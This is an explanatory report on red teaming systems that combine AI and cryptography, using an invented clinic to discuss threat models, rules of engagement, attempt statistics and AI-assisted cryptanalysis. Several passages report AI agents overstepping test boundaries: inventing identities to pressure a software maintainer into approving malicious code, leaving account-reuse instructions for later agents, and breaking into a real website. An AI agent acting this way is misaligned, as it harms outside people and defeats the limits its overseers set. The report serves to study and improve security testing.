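# Red teaming systems that combine AI with cryptography: methods, limits of simulation and evidence

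## The systems under test and the attackers they face

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, as a chosen kind of adversary would, to find out how it fails. Security specialists have done this to computer networks for decades and to AI models for a few years. Many systems now depend on both AI and cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving where it came from, for their security. Testing these systems is harder than testing either part alone, because an attacker needs only one weakness, which can be in either part.

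A break-in at Microsoft shows how a system can fail while its cryptography works as designed. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that studied major incidents for the US government, a hacking group with ties to China got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations. Microsoft's mail servers admit anyone who presents a valid token, a digital pass that carries Microsoft's signature. The group had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to issue its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the tokens open business and government mail too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off.

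Microsoft soon had high confidence that someone had stolen the key. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses to explain the intrusion, including a far-fetched one that the adversary had a quantum computer, and nine months later the company still did not know how or when the theft happened. The intruders therefore very probably did not break the mathematics, though nobody has shown this. The State Department detected them through a custom alert it had set up on a log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied only to customers on a premium plan. Staff investigated the alert even though it had given false alarms before.

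### Two ways of combining AI with cryptography

A combined system is one whose security depends on both an AI component and cryptography. It comes in two main forms.

In the first, AI guards an encrypted system. Encryption hides the content of traffic from the network's defenders as well as from thieves, so an intrusion detector (software that flags suspicious activity, usually by machine learning) must rely on which machines connect, when and how often they do so, and how much data they exchange. It may also use logs, as the State Department's alert did. If a trained model replaced that alert, the mail service would become a combined system, with signatures controlling access and the model responsible for detecting anyone who gained it wrongly.

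In the other form, cryptography protects the AI model, its training data, or its users. The encrypted connection between a phone and a chatbot is a simple example. More ambitious schemes let a server run a model on data that stays encrypted throughout, so a hospital could get a prediction about a scan without showing the scan to the company that owns the model. A single service can take both forms if its provider encrypts customers' conversations and also runs a detector over its own network.

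### The cryptography in brief

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The most widely used symmetric cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2001. Its shortest key is 128 bits long. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every key of that length. Cryptographers express such estimates as a security level. A scheme with 128 bits of security takes about 2^128 operations to break.

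Both ends need the same key, though, and they may have had no earlier contact. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Because public-key methods are slow, two machines typically use them only to agree on a symmetric key, which they then use to encrypt the data. Digital signatures also use a key pair, with the private key used to sign and the public key used to check the signature. When someone visits a website, the browser checks a signature to make sure it has reached the real site, agrees on a symmetric key with it, and uses that key to encrypt the traffic. The forged passes in the Microsoft case got through the signature check because a signature made with a stolen copy of a private key is as valid as one made by the key's owner.

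Public-key cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but hard to solve. The two main public-key methods in web security are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a related problem about points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer would solve both problems. Traffic encrypted today is also at risk, because an eavesdropper can store it until such a computer exists. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a press release in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already storing traffic for this purpose.

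Post-quantum standards exist to protect against attacks by quantum computers. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers, but its security rests on mathematical problems that researchers believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers could solve efficiently. NIST chose its standards through public competitions in which rival teams attacked one another's designs. ML-KEM, formerly Kyber, is the standard method for agreeing on a secret key. Its security rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

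### Where such systems fail

Cryptography can fail in its mathematics, in its implementation or in the handling of its keys. AI adds a fourth place, the model.

A mathematical failure means that the scheme itself is weaker than people thought. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers completely broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, in an hour on a laptop. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Three days earlier the NSA and two other US agencies had judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. NIST (2026) has told organisations to speed up their move to the new standards.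 Nobody in a position to know has named the algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected guesses from outsiders, which point mostly to elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer.

Implementation failures are mistakes in the code or hardware that carries out a sound scheme. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. Soghoian recounts that it let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords. An implementation can also leak secrets without any bug in the usual sense, through side channels, which are by-products of a computation such as its timing, power use or message sizes.

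Poor handling of keys caused the damage at Microsoft, and it keeps happening. Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to a cryptocurrency account. In October 2026 the company said that a breach of its website had exposed the key used to prove that a device is genuine, so counterfeit wallets can now pass the check. Keystone plans to destroy 18,835 wallets in response (The Hacker News, *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key*, 2026).

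The AI model fails in different ways from the cryptography. An attacker can fool it, for example by adjusting malicious traffic until a detector classes it as normal. The model can also leak training data, either by repeating pieces of it or by answering in ways that reveal whether it included a given person's record. Encryption does not protect a secret that the model includes in its answer. Flaws in the model are also harder to fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw, whereas researchers have studied inputs that fool image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress against them. Conventional computing has a few flaws that are this hard to fix, such as the Spectre family in modern processors, but they are common in AI models. If a red team fools a detector, the owner may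 therefore be unable to patch it and have to redesign the system around the weakness.

### What AI does for an attacker

An AI-driven attack is one in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work. That work takes several forms, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Mathematical analysis by AI is the newest kind of attack. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos Preview analyze HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had withstood two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance and at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model found an attack that cut the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK is a candidate standard that is not yet in use, and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought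 the timing was nearly ideal because the world is still choosing its new algorithms and can drop the weak ones. He made an exception for the possibility that AI might undermine all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on at once.

AI also finds flaws in code. Before working on the mathematics, the same model had found exploitable mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. This skill is probably more useful to most attackers, because they can use a bug in deployed software immediately, which is usually not true of a better attack on a cipher.

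Noise makes side-channel attacks difficult. A chip's power draw varies very slightly with the secret bits it is handling, and the chip's other activity hides that variation. An attacker who owns an identical chip can record its power draw while it works with known keys, train a neural network on the recordings, and then apply the network to the target.

An AI agent running an intrusion explores a network, decides what to try next and tries it. In November 2026 the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis said that such an attack had exposed the names, password hashes and live tokens of all its users (The Hacker News, *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services*, 2026). A hash is a one-way scrambling of a password, so the thief still has to guess the password, whereas a live token, like the forged Microsoft passes, logs its holder straight in. A few weeks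 later, *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) described the theft of more than 50,000 secrets, tokens and keys from servers around the world, which thieves can use without breaking any encryption.

The attacker can also be an AI model, and the attack can be unintentional. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

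Finally, a language model can write fluent, personal and deceptive messages to thousands of employees for very little money, and an employee who believes one may approve the attacker's login. The resulting connection will be properly encrypted and authenticated, even though the attacker is the one using it. Real attacks tend to combine these abilities. For example, an attacker might use a message to get access to a laptop, run an agent on it to find a key, and then use the key to decrypt the mail.

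### What red teaming is and what it is not

Several other kinds of security work resemble red teaming, and the Microsoft case helps to separate them.

In vulnerability scanning, a program automatically compares a system's software and settings with a list of known problems. A good scanner might have flagged a signing key past its planned retirement date, but it would not have shown what a thief could do with the key. In penetration testing, people look for ways into an agreed part of the system and prove that those ways work. Testers assigned to the consumer login service could have tested it thoroughly without ever trying a consumer pass on a government mailbox.

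A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with researchers at three universities, measures how well language models attack a collection of ciphers. Its results describe the models, so a company can learn little from them about its own network. Within its limits, a mathematical proof of security offers the strongest guarantee of all these. It shows that anyone who breaks a scheme, in a precisely defined sense, could also solve some problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. Such a proof could have covered Microsoft's signatures completely and would have stayed true throughout the intrusion, because proofs of this kind assume that the private key stays secret.

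A red team starts from an adversary and a goal, such as an intelligence service that wants an ambassador's mail. It writes these down in a threat model, a statement of who the attackers are, what they want and know, and what they can reach and spend. It then takes whatever route works and usually also tests whether the defenders notice. This is realistic but covers less of the system, so while a successful attack proves that a route exists, a failed one shows only that this team did not find a route in the time it had.

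*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, red stood for the Soviet Union. The NSA applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems, and commercial "tiger teams" followed in the 1990s. AI developers took up the term after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

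For language models, red teaming has often come to mean just that people converse with a model and try to draw out harmful or incorrect answers, without considering a particular adversary or the system around the model. Majumdar and colleagues object that this loses the original purpose, which was to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. They would extend red teaming to every stage of a system's life, from first idea to retirement, and include lawyers and managers. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cybersecurity red teaming, with realistic adversaries and formal rules of engagement. Others hold that AI differs too much from ordinary software for this approach and needs its own institutions. For combined systems, Sinha and colleagues have the stronger argument, because however much a model differs from a cipher, an intruder encounters both in the same system,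 and parts that are each secure can still be insecure together.

Only a handful of published tests have attacked the AI and the cryptography in a system together. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers described this, but none reported breaking into the conventional software around the model. The Argus Lab at Duke University, which works on both AI and cryptography, calls the overlap between the two fields "relatively understudied" on its page *AI and Cryptography*. Most of the evidence about combined systems therefore comes from tests of a single part, such as a cipher, a chip, a detector or an encrypted service.

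## Planning a test and deciding how many attacks are enough

How much a test can show depends mostly on what the testers and the system's owner decide before the first attack. They have to agree on the claim to test, the attacker to imitate, the access and resources that attacker will have, what counts as success, and when to stop. An invented clinic can serve as an example.

The clinic keeps its patients' records in an encrypted database. Its two sites exchange data over connections that use ML-KEM to agree on keys. A separate machine, the key server, stores the keys that decrypt the records and releases those keys to approved programs. An intrusion detector monitors the network using a machine-learning model trained on three months of the clinic's traffic. An AI assistant looks up records for the staff and answers questions about them. The director wants to know whether the records are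 secure.

### Claims that can fail

Nobody can test that question as it stands. No experiment could show that the records are secure against everyone, and anyone can refute it by imagining a strong enough attacker, such as one who bribes the director. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing AI models against deliberately misleading inputs, likewise notes that a claim about an AI defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute unless the defender specifies an attacker. The clinic needs narrower claims, each with an outcome that would prove it wrong.

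| Claim | Method | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who records the traffic between the two sites cannot read it, even with a future quantum computer | Review of published attacks on ML-KEM, and a check that every connection really uses it | A practical attack on ML-KEM, or a connection that falls back to an older method |
| An intruder who controls one office computer cannot get a decryption key from the key server within two weeks | Penetration test of the key server, including its code and settings | One key in the testers' hands |
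| If someone copies more than 500 records out over the network, the detector raises an alarm within an hour | Repeated simulated thefts by testers who know the detector and adapt to it | More missed thefts than a limit the clinic sets in advance |
| A receptionist cannot get the assistant to reveal a record that receptionists may not see | Many attempts to trick the assistant, using invented patients | One such record in an answer |

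The clinic's testers can add little to what cryptographers already know about ML-KEM, so they should spend their time on how the clinic has set it up. The detector will sometimes miss something, so the claim about it should include a rate. A single leaked key, however, may be enough to decrypt the whole database.

Even if all four claims are true, the records could still get out. A thief might persuade the help desk to reset a doctor's password and then read the records as that doctor. So the clinic also needs a full red-team exercise against the records. The narrower tests remain useful because they take less effort to repeat and make it easier to see which part failed.

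### The attacker and what the attacker knows

For the threat model, network red teams usually choose particular groups to imitate, using intelligence about their resources and habits. The clinic's most likely attacker is perhaps a criminal gang that copies records and threatens to publish them. The testers might assume that the gang has bought one receptionist's password, uses an AI agent to explore the network, and moves on to an easier victim after two weeks. A foreign intelligence service might instead record the traffic between the two sites and wait years for a quantum computer, without ever entering the network, so the testers would learn nothing about this threat by imitating the gang for two weeks.

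A threat model also prevents wasted effort. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that researchers studying jailbreaks (prompts that make a chatbot break its rules) often fail to ask whether an attacker could get the same material from a web search. The clinic would make the same mistake if it spent a week tricking the assistant into revealing appointment times that any receptionist can look up in the booking system.

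The threat model also affects how to read a surprising result. If a tester walks out of the building with a backup disk, the clinic has learned something important, but the claim about the detector still stands because it was about copying over the network. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that an attack outside an AI defence's stated threat model is worth publishing but does not break the defence.

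Testers can follow the standard assumption in cryptography, that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even then. It comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The clinic can replace a leaked key quickly, but if it relied on a secret cipher, one leak would force it to replace the software on every machine.

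Carlini and colleagues argue that the principle should also apply to AI defences. They accept that a defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each input can qualify. A fixed random adjustment to a model's output does not qualify, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the output with the expected answer.

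The clinic's detector is a poor secret by this standard. Replacing it could mean collecting months of new traffic, and an intruder can learn about it by seeing which actions set off a response. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) adds that an insider could leak a model, or that someone with access to a device running it could recover it from the software. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) points out that anyone who can eavesdrop on the protected application can build a close copy without stealing the model, by gathering roughly the same harmless data that the detector learned from. A gang that already controls one of the clinic's computers may be well placed to do this.

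The testers should therefore get the detector's full details. Many real thieves will know less, so the clinic can also run a second round with testers who know nothing about the detector. The gap between the two results would show how much of the detector's protection depends on secrecy and could be lost in a single leak. The second round is not enough on its own. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, which is no evidence that the defence will withstand later attacks.

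### The boundary and the rules of engagement

The boundary of the target is the list of machines, accounts, people and premises that the testers may attack. The clinic's networks, key server and detector clearly belong inside it. The assistant is harder to place because its model runs on a supplier's computers, which the clinic cannot give anyone permission to attack. The testers can question the assistant through the clinic's own accounts, but they need the supplier's consent to go further. Real thieves will ignore this boundary, so the clinic should remember that anything outside it is untested.

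It may be safer to attack a copy of the system filled with invented patient records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar when it ran AI agents against a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the live version. One basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity. A copy can reveal such gaps in detection, but it cannot show whether the clinic's only network administrator would read an alarm on a Friday evening.

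The testers and the owner then write the rules of engagement. NIST's glossary defines these as detailed guidelines and constraints for a security test, which also give the team authority to carry out defined activities without asking again. At the clinic, they might forbid any attack that could interrupt care, allow deceptive phone calls to the help desk but not to patients, and name a person the testers can call at any hour. NIST's technical guide to security testing warns that penetration tests can damage systems or put them out of action, and that experienced testers reduce this risk but can't eliminate it. The guide therefore puts the rules, the goals and management's approval in a planning phase, before any attacks begin.

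Sinha and colleagues describe the rules as duties for both the owner and the testers. The owner defines the scope and the evidence it wants, and protects good-faith testers from legal trouble. The testers stay within the scope, keep to the chosen threat model, and report what they find. Both should know in advance who will tell outside suppliers about a flaw. In an example Sinha and colleagues give of what can go wrong, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. If the clinic's testers find a flaw in the assistant, other clinics that use the same product probably have it too.

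AI attackers make written rules less reliable. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran AI agents 122 times on a cyber range, an isolated practice network, but gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to press a maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

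OpenAI (2026), whose model was responsible for two of the 19 actions, reports that the agents' prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. OpenAI also describes a mishap at Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An invented target in one exercise shared its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

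The clinic cannot count on an agent to stop and ask if it finds the wrong company's website, as a human tester probably would. It should enforce the boundary in the network by blocking every outside address the agent does not need, and have someone watch the runs live with the power to end them. The testers should also check that the task can be solved within the boundary. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the boundary. AISI thinks this may have pushed the agent towards forbidden routes, although agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

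### One red team or two

The clinic could hire specialists in breaking into networks, specialists in attacking AI models, or a mixed team. Sinha and colleagues, who see AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, favour combining the skills. They point out that most AI products are a model surrounded by many layers of ordinary software. Cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices without starting again each time. They also have much that AI red teams mostly lack, including structured threat models, rules of engagement, channels for reporting flaws to suppliers, and well-maintained tools. Extending these to AI should be quicker and cheaper than building them again.

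Sinha and colleagues distinguish AI models from ordinary programs. An ordinary flaw usually comes from a specific mistake, such as a wrong access setting, which an engineer can find by reading the code. A model can fail on rare inputs that nobody predicted, and even its developers may be unable to explain why. Testers therefore need to vary their inputs, repeat their attempts and look deliberately for rare failures. The model and its training data are also valuable, which gives attackers more to steal. Because some model weaknesses have no known fix, they want owners to design systems that stay safe when the model fails. For example, the clinic could let the assistant fetch only those records that the logged-in user may already open, so a receptionist would gain very little by tricking it.

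Advocates of separate institutions want AI to have its own centres for coordinating disclosure and its own reward schemes for people who report flaws. They worry that applying cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. That may be a fair concern for a company developing a model, but the clinic has bought a finished product and connected it to a key server, so it needs testers who can follow an attack from one to the other.

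Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to cover a system's whole life. They separate tests of the model (the micro level) from tests of the whole system (the macro level), and add a "meta" level for how the parts, the people and the surroundings affect one another. At the clinic, macro-level work would begin before anyone bought the assistant, by asking whether the staff needed AI for this job. It would continue after the clinic stopped using the assistant, because old backups might still contain patients' questions and answers. Testers at the micro and macro levels should share their findings with each other. If the assistant turns out to hold a password for the key server, for example, the people testing the model should hear about it and change their priorities.

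Majumdar and colleagues also want monitoring to continue after the test, because systems and their surroundings change. If the clinic opens a third site, its normal traffic will no longer match what the detector learned, and last year's result may not hold. They acknowledge that their programme needs tools that do not yet exist and a lot of coordination, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically. It is hard to see how a clinic would pass or fail such a programme. It is probably most useful at the start, when people choose the claims, because asking why the assistant can reach every record may lead them to remove a danger that testers would otherwise spend weeks measuring.

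### What the attacker may spend and what counts as a result

An attacker has limited time, money, computing power and attempts. The test plan should set a separate limit for each, since an attacker may have plenty of one and little of another. For example, a gang with a lot of computing power may still get only five guesses at a password before the account locks.

The European Commission's (2025) rules for testing banks and other financial firms require the active red-team phase to last at least 12 weeks and testers to report at least weekly. The clinic's two weeks look short by comparison, though a small clinic has fewer machines to attack and much less money to pay testers.

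Computing power matters most when the attacker is an AI agent. Developers measure a model's work in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, AI agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so later gains cost much more than early ones. Even so, the average run under the 50-million limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. If the clinic stops its AI attacker at two million tokens, it is testing only against a thief who would spend less than $10.

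Irregular also suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This figure is high when the spending limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra money goes into attempts that are already hopeless. The clinic could compare the lowest cost per success with what a gang might earn from stealing the clinic's records. An attack that works once in 50 attempts at $10 each costs about $500 per success, which would deter few extortionists.

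The success criterion should be clear enough that nobody can dispute the result afterwards. For the key server, testers can plant a key that protects only invented records and count the attack as successful if they can produce that key. The detector's criterion is more complicated because the clinic cares about false alarms as well as missed thefts. A detector that raised an alarm every minute would catch every theft, but the staff would soon ignore it. The criterion could therefore be that the detector misses no more than one theft in ten and raises no more than two false alarms a day.

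A comparison condition shows whether the component under test made any difference. Suppose the detector catches 38 of 40 simulated thefts, and a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever a computer sends out more than a gigabyte in an hour catches 37. The detector has then shown little advantage over the rule. Similarly, to learn whether AI adds to the danger, the clinic needs to know how far a person with standard tools gets with the same time and money. It should also try more than one AI model, since AISI found when it tested its own systems that different models had different strengths.

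The last step in planning is to set a rule for when the test ends. Without one, an owner who wants good news can stop after a week without findings, and testers who want a finding can continue until they have one. The European rules address this by requiring the firm's control team, the testers, the supervising test managers and the threat-intelligence provider to agree on when the active phase ends. For attacks that testers can repeat easily, the simplest rule is a fixed number of attempts.

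### What forty failures show

Suppose the testers try 40 times to trick the assistant into revealing a forbidden record, and fail every time. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually find the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, because an unbroken run of failures would be quite surprising at any higher success rate. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

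If 40 attacks in a row fail, the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate is 7.2%, so the assistant might still give way about once in every 14 attempts. It takes 300 straight failures to bring the bound down to 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and advises using it for more than 30 cases. With ten failures, the rule gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

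Even a success rate of a few per cent can matter, because an attacker can keep trying. If a trick works on the assistant 0.5% of the time, the clinic's 40 attempts would have about an 82% chance of missing it. A gang that ran a script overnight and made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.995^1000) of succeeding at least once.

The clinic can also start from the risk it will accept and work out how many tests it needs. If an attacker with 1,000 attempts should have no more than about a 5% chance of getting even one record, the success rate per attempt must be below roughly 0.005%. To support that, the testers would need about 60,000 failed attacks and no successes, or 60 failures for every attempt the attacker gets. A script might run that many attacks against the assistant, but testers cannot stage 60,000 two-week intrusions. Limiting the attacker's attempts is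 often easier. If the assistant locks an account after 20 suspicious requests, about 1,200 failed attacks with no successes would support the same 5% limit, at least against a gang that controls only one account.

Random attempts are also inefficient for finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly. So 40 carefully designed attempts can reveal more than thousands of careless ones, although all attempts count equally in the formula.

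### Why the failures may count for even less

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent attempts that share one success rate. Forty runs of an AI agent fit this assumption badly. The model makes different random choices each time, but its training, prompt and tools stay the same. If the model does not know a particular trick, all 40 runs will probably miss it. The bound may then be correct for this model with this prompt, but it may not hold for a gang that uses a different model or prompt. Suppose that the clinic instead tried five models eight times each, and all of them failed. For estimating what share of comparable models could break in, the sample size is closer to five than to 40, and five failures are consistent with a share as high as 45%.

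Runs can also influence one another more directly. During AISI's incident in July 2026, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A mistake in the set-up can spoil many runs at once, as the faulty prompts did. Testers should restore the system to the same state before each run, and check a few runs by hand before counting any failures.

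A larger token budget can overturn a negative result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones", a cyber range that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped each attempt at 10 million could have recorded only failures, however many attempts they ran. They could then have calculated a reassuringly low bound on the success rate, but it would not have applied to an attacker using three times as many tokens. AISI therefore recommends reporting success as a curve over a range of budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

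In AISI's tests, more computing helped most on tasks such as coding and hacking, where an agent can check its own work. But on a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. At the clinic, an agent attacking the key server can see at once whether a stolen key works. An agent trying to evade the detector may get no such feedback unless it has a copy of the detector to practise on, which is another reason to give the testers one.

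A better model can also overturn the result, sometimes within weeks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May the institute had received a newer version of the same model, which solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. An owner relying on the April result could not have told from the model's name that it had changed.

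One working attack is enough to prove a flaw. If the testers get a key from the clinic's key server on the 41st attempt, the claim is false despite the 40 earlier failures. The clinic only has to check that the attack did not depend on some peculiarity of the test copy. Fixing the flaw changes the system, so the testers then have to start counting failures from zero again.

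## Testing the mathematics behind the encryption

The clinic's claim about recorded traffic depends on ML-KEM, but the clinic would learn almost nothing from two weeks of attacks on ML-KEM. Cryptographers judge a scheme's strength in other ways, which work well until someone thinks of a better attack, and in 2026 AI models began to produce ideas for such attacks.

### How a scheme earns confidence

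Designers of a public-key scheme start from a mathematical problem they believe is hard, as Matthew Green wrote in *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* (Cryptography Engineering, 2024). They then prove that breaking the scheme would require solving that problem. For ML-KEM, the problem is a version of "learning with errors". Even with this proof, the problem itself could turn out to be easy.

The mathematician Oded Regev gave a reason to think learning with errors is hard. He showed that anyone who could solve it could also, with a quantum computer, find fairly short vectors (steps from one point to another) in any lattice, including the most difficult ones. However, his argument requires more noise than ML-KEM uses. It supports the general design but does not determine how long a key should be.

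Designers estimate the security level as the amount of computation the best known attack would need at the chosen key length. An attack that needs less may exist that nobody has found, so the estimate deserves more trust when many capable people have spent years looking for one in public. Even then the estimate can be wrong, as it was for SIKE, the candidate that a laptop broke in an hour. The idea behind SIKE dated from 2011, but the attack that broke it appeared only in 2022.

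Claimed attacks need the same scrutiny. On 10 April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a quantum algorithm that would have solved learning with errors efficiently for certain amounts of noise. Eight days later, two other researchers independently found a bug in the algorithm's ninth step that Chen could not repair. In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Bruce Schneier said the original claim had not surprised him. He thought cryptographers had analysed lattice schemes far too little to be confident in them.

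### What a failed attack measures

At a security level of 128 bits, breaking the encryption is expected to take about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, operations. Suppose the clinic's testers rent computers that together perform a trillion operations a second for 13 days. They complete about 2^60 operations and find nothing. That is 2^-68 of the work, or about one part in 300 billion billion.

If testers guess 2^60 keys without success, the scheme could still be much weaker than intended. Against a scheme with only 80 bits of security, that many guesses would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success. The failure therefore cannot distinguish an 80-bit scheme, which a well-funded attacker might break, from a 128-bit scheme, which nobody could break by guessing. More sophisticated attacks are even less informative when they stop early, because many of them reveal no part of the key until the calculation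 is nearly complete.

### Extrapolating from weakened versions

Testers attack versions of the scheme that are weak enough to break, measure how the computing resources needed grow as the versions get stronger, and use this to estimate what breaking the full version would require.

A cipher such as AES scrambles a message by repeating the same steps in rounds, so testers can weaken it by removing some. In work that Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its type on a seven-round version of AES with a 128-bit key, which normally has ten rounds. The attack requires 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice to be encrypted under the unknown key, which is far more than anyone could obtain. One stage of the older attack had to try 256 values of a guess. Claude found a way to make that guess unnecessary, and after accounting for other added and saved work,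 the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

The improvement was larger for LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Anyone who had used the earlier attack to estimate how much harder LEA becomes to break with each round would have been badly wrong. LEA itself had not changed, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

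Testers study lattice schemes by attacking smaller lattices. The main attacks on ML-KEM search for short vectors in one block of dimensions at a time, and the number of operations grows roughly as 2^(0.292*b*), where *b* is the number of dimensions in a block. Testers can run the attack on small blocks, check that the measured times follow this curve, and extend the curve to larger blocks. Breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM requires a block size of about 400, or about 2^117 operations, not counting further overheads such as memory.

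The risk is that researchers could lower the exponent of 0.292 further. The best figure was 0.415 in 2008, and they reduced it to 0.292 in several steps by 2016. For a block size of 400, that lowers the estimate from 2^166 to 2^117. Even if every measurement made with the 2008 method had been accurate, the extrapolation would still have been too high by a factor of 2^49.

HAWK, the signature scheme that Claude weakened in the same month, failed in a related way. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI just cracked post quantum* (2026), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions. They said this did not affect HAWK at the time, but Claude then found the symmetry that made their result apply to HAWK. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's competition. Green noted in Cryptography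 Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme whose security depends on a different problem.

The AES work also shows that an AI model's failure to find an attack can be weak evidence that none exists. In the first runs, Claude found nothing and reported that AES was too well studied to yield anything. Someone who stopped there could have reported that AES had withstood a frontier model. Instead, a researcher told Claude that models tend to give up on such problems because they believe them impossible, and pressed it to look for new ideas. Claude found the improved attack within days.

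Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The HAWK and LEA attacks were easier to check because they run from start to finish, so a tester can pick a random key and see whether the attack recovers it.

### Learning with errors

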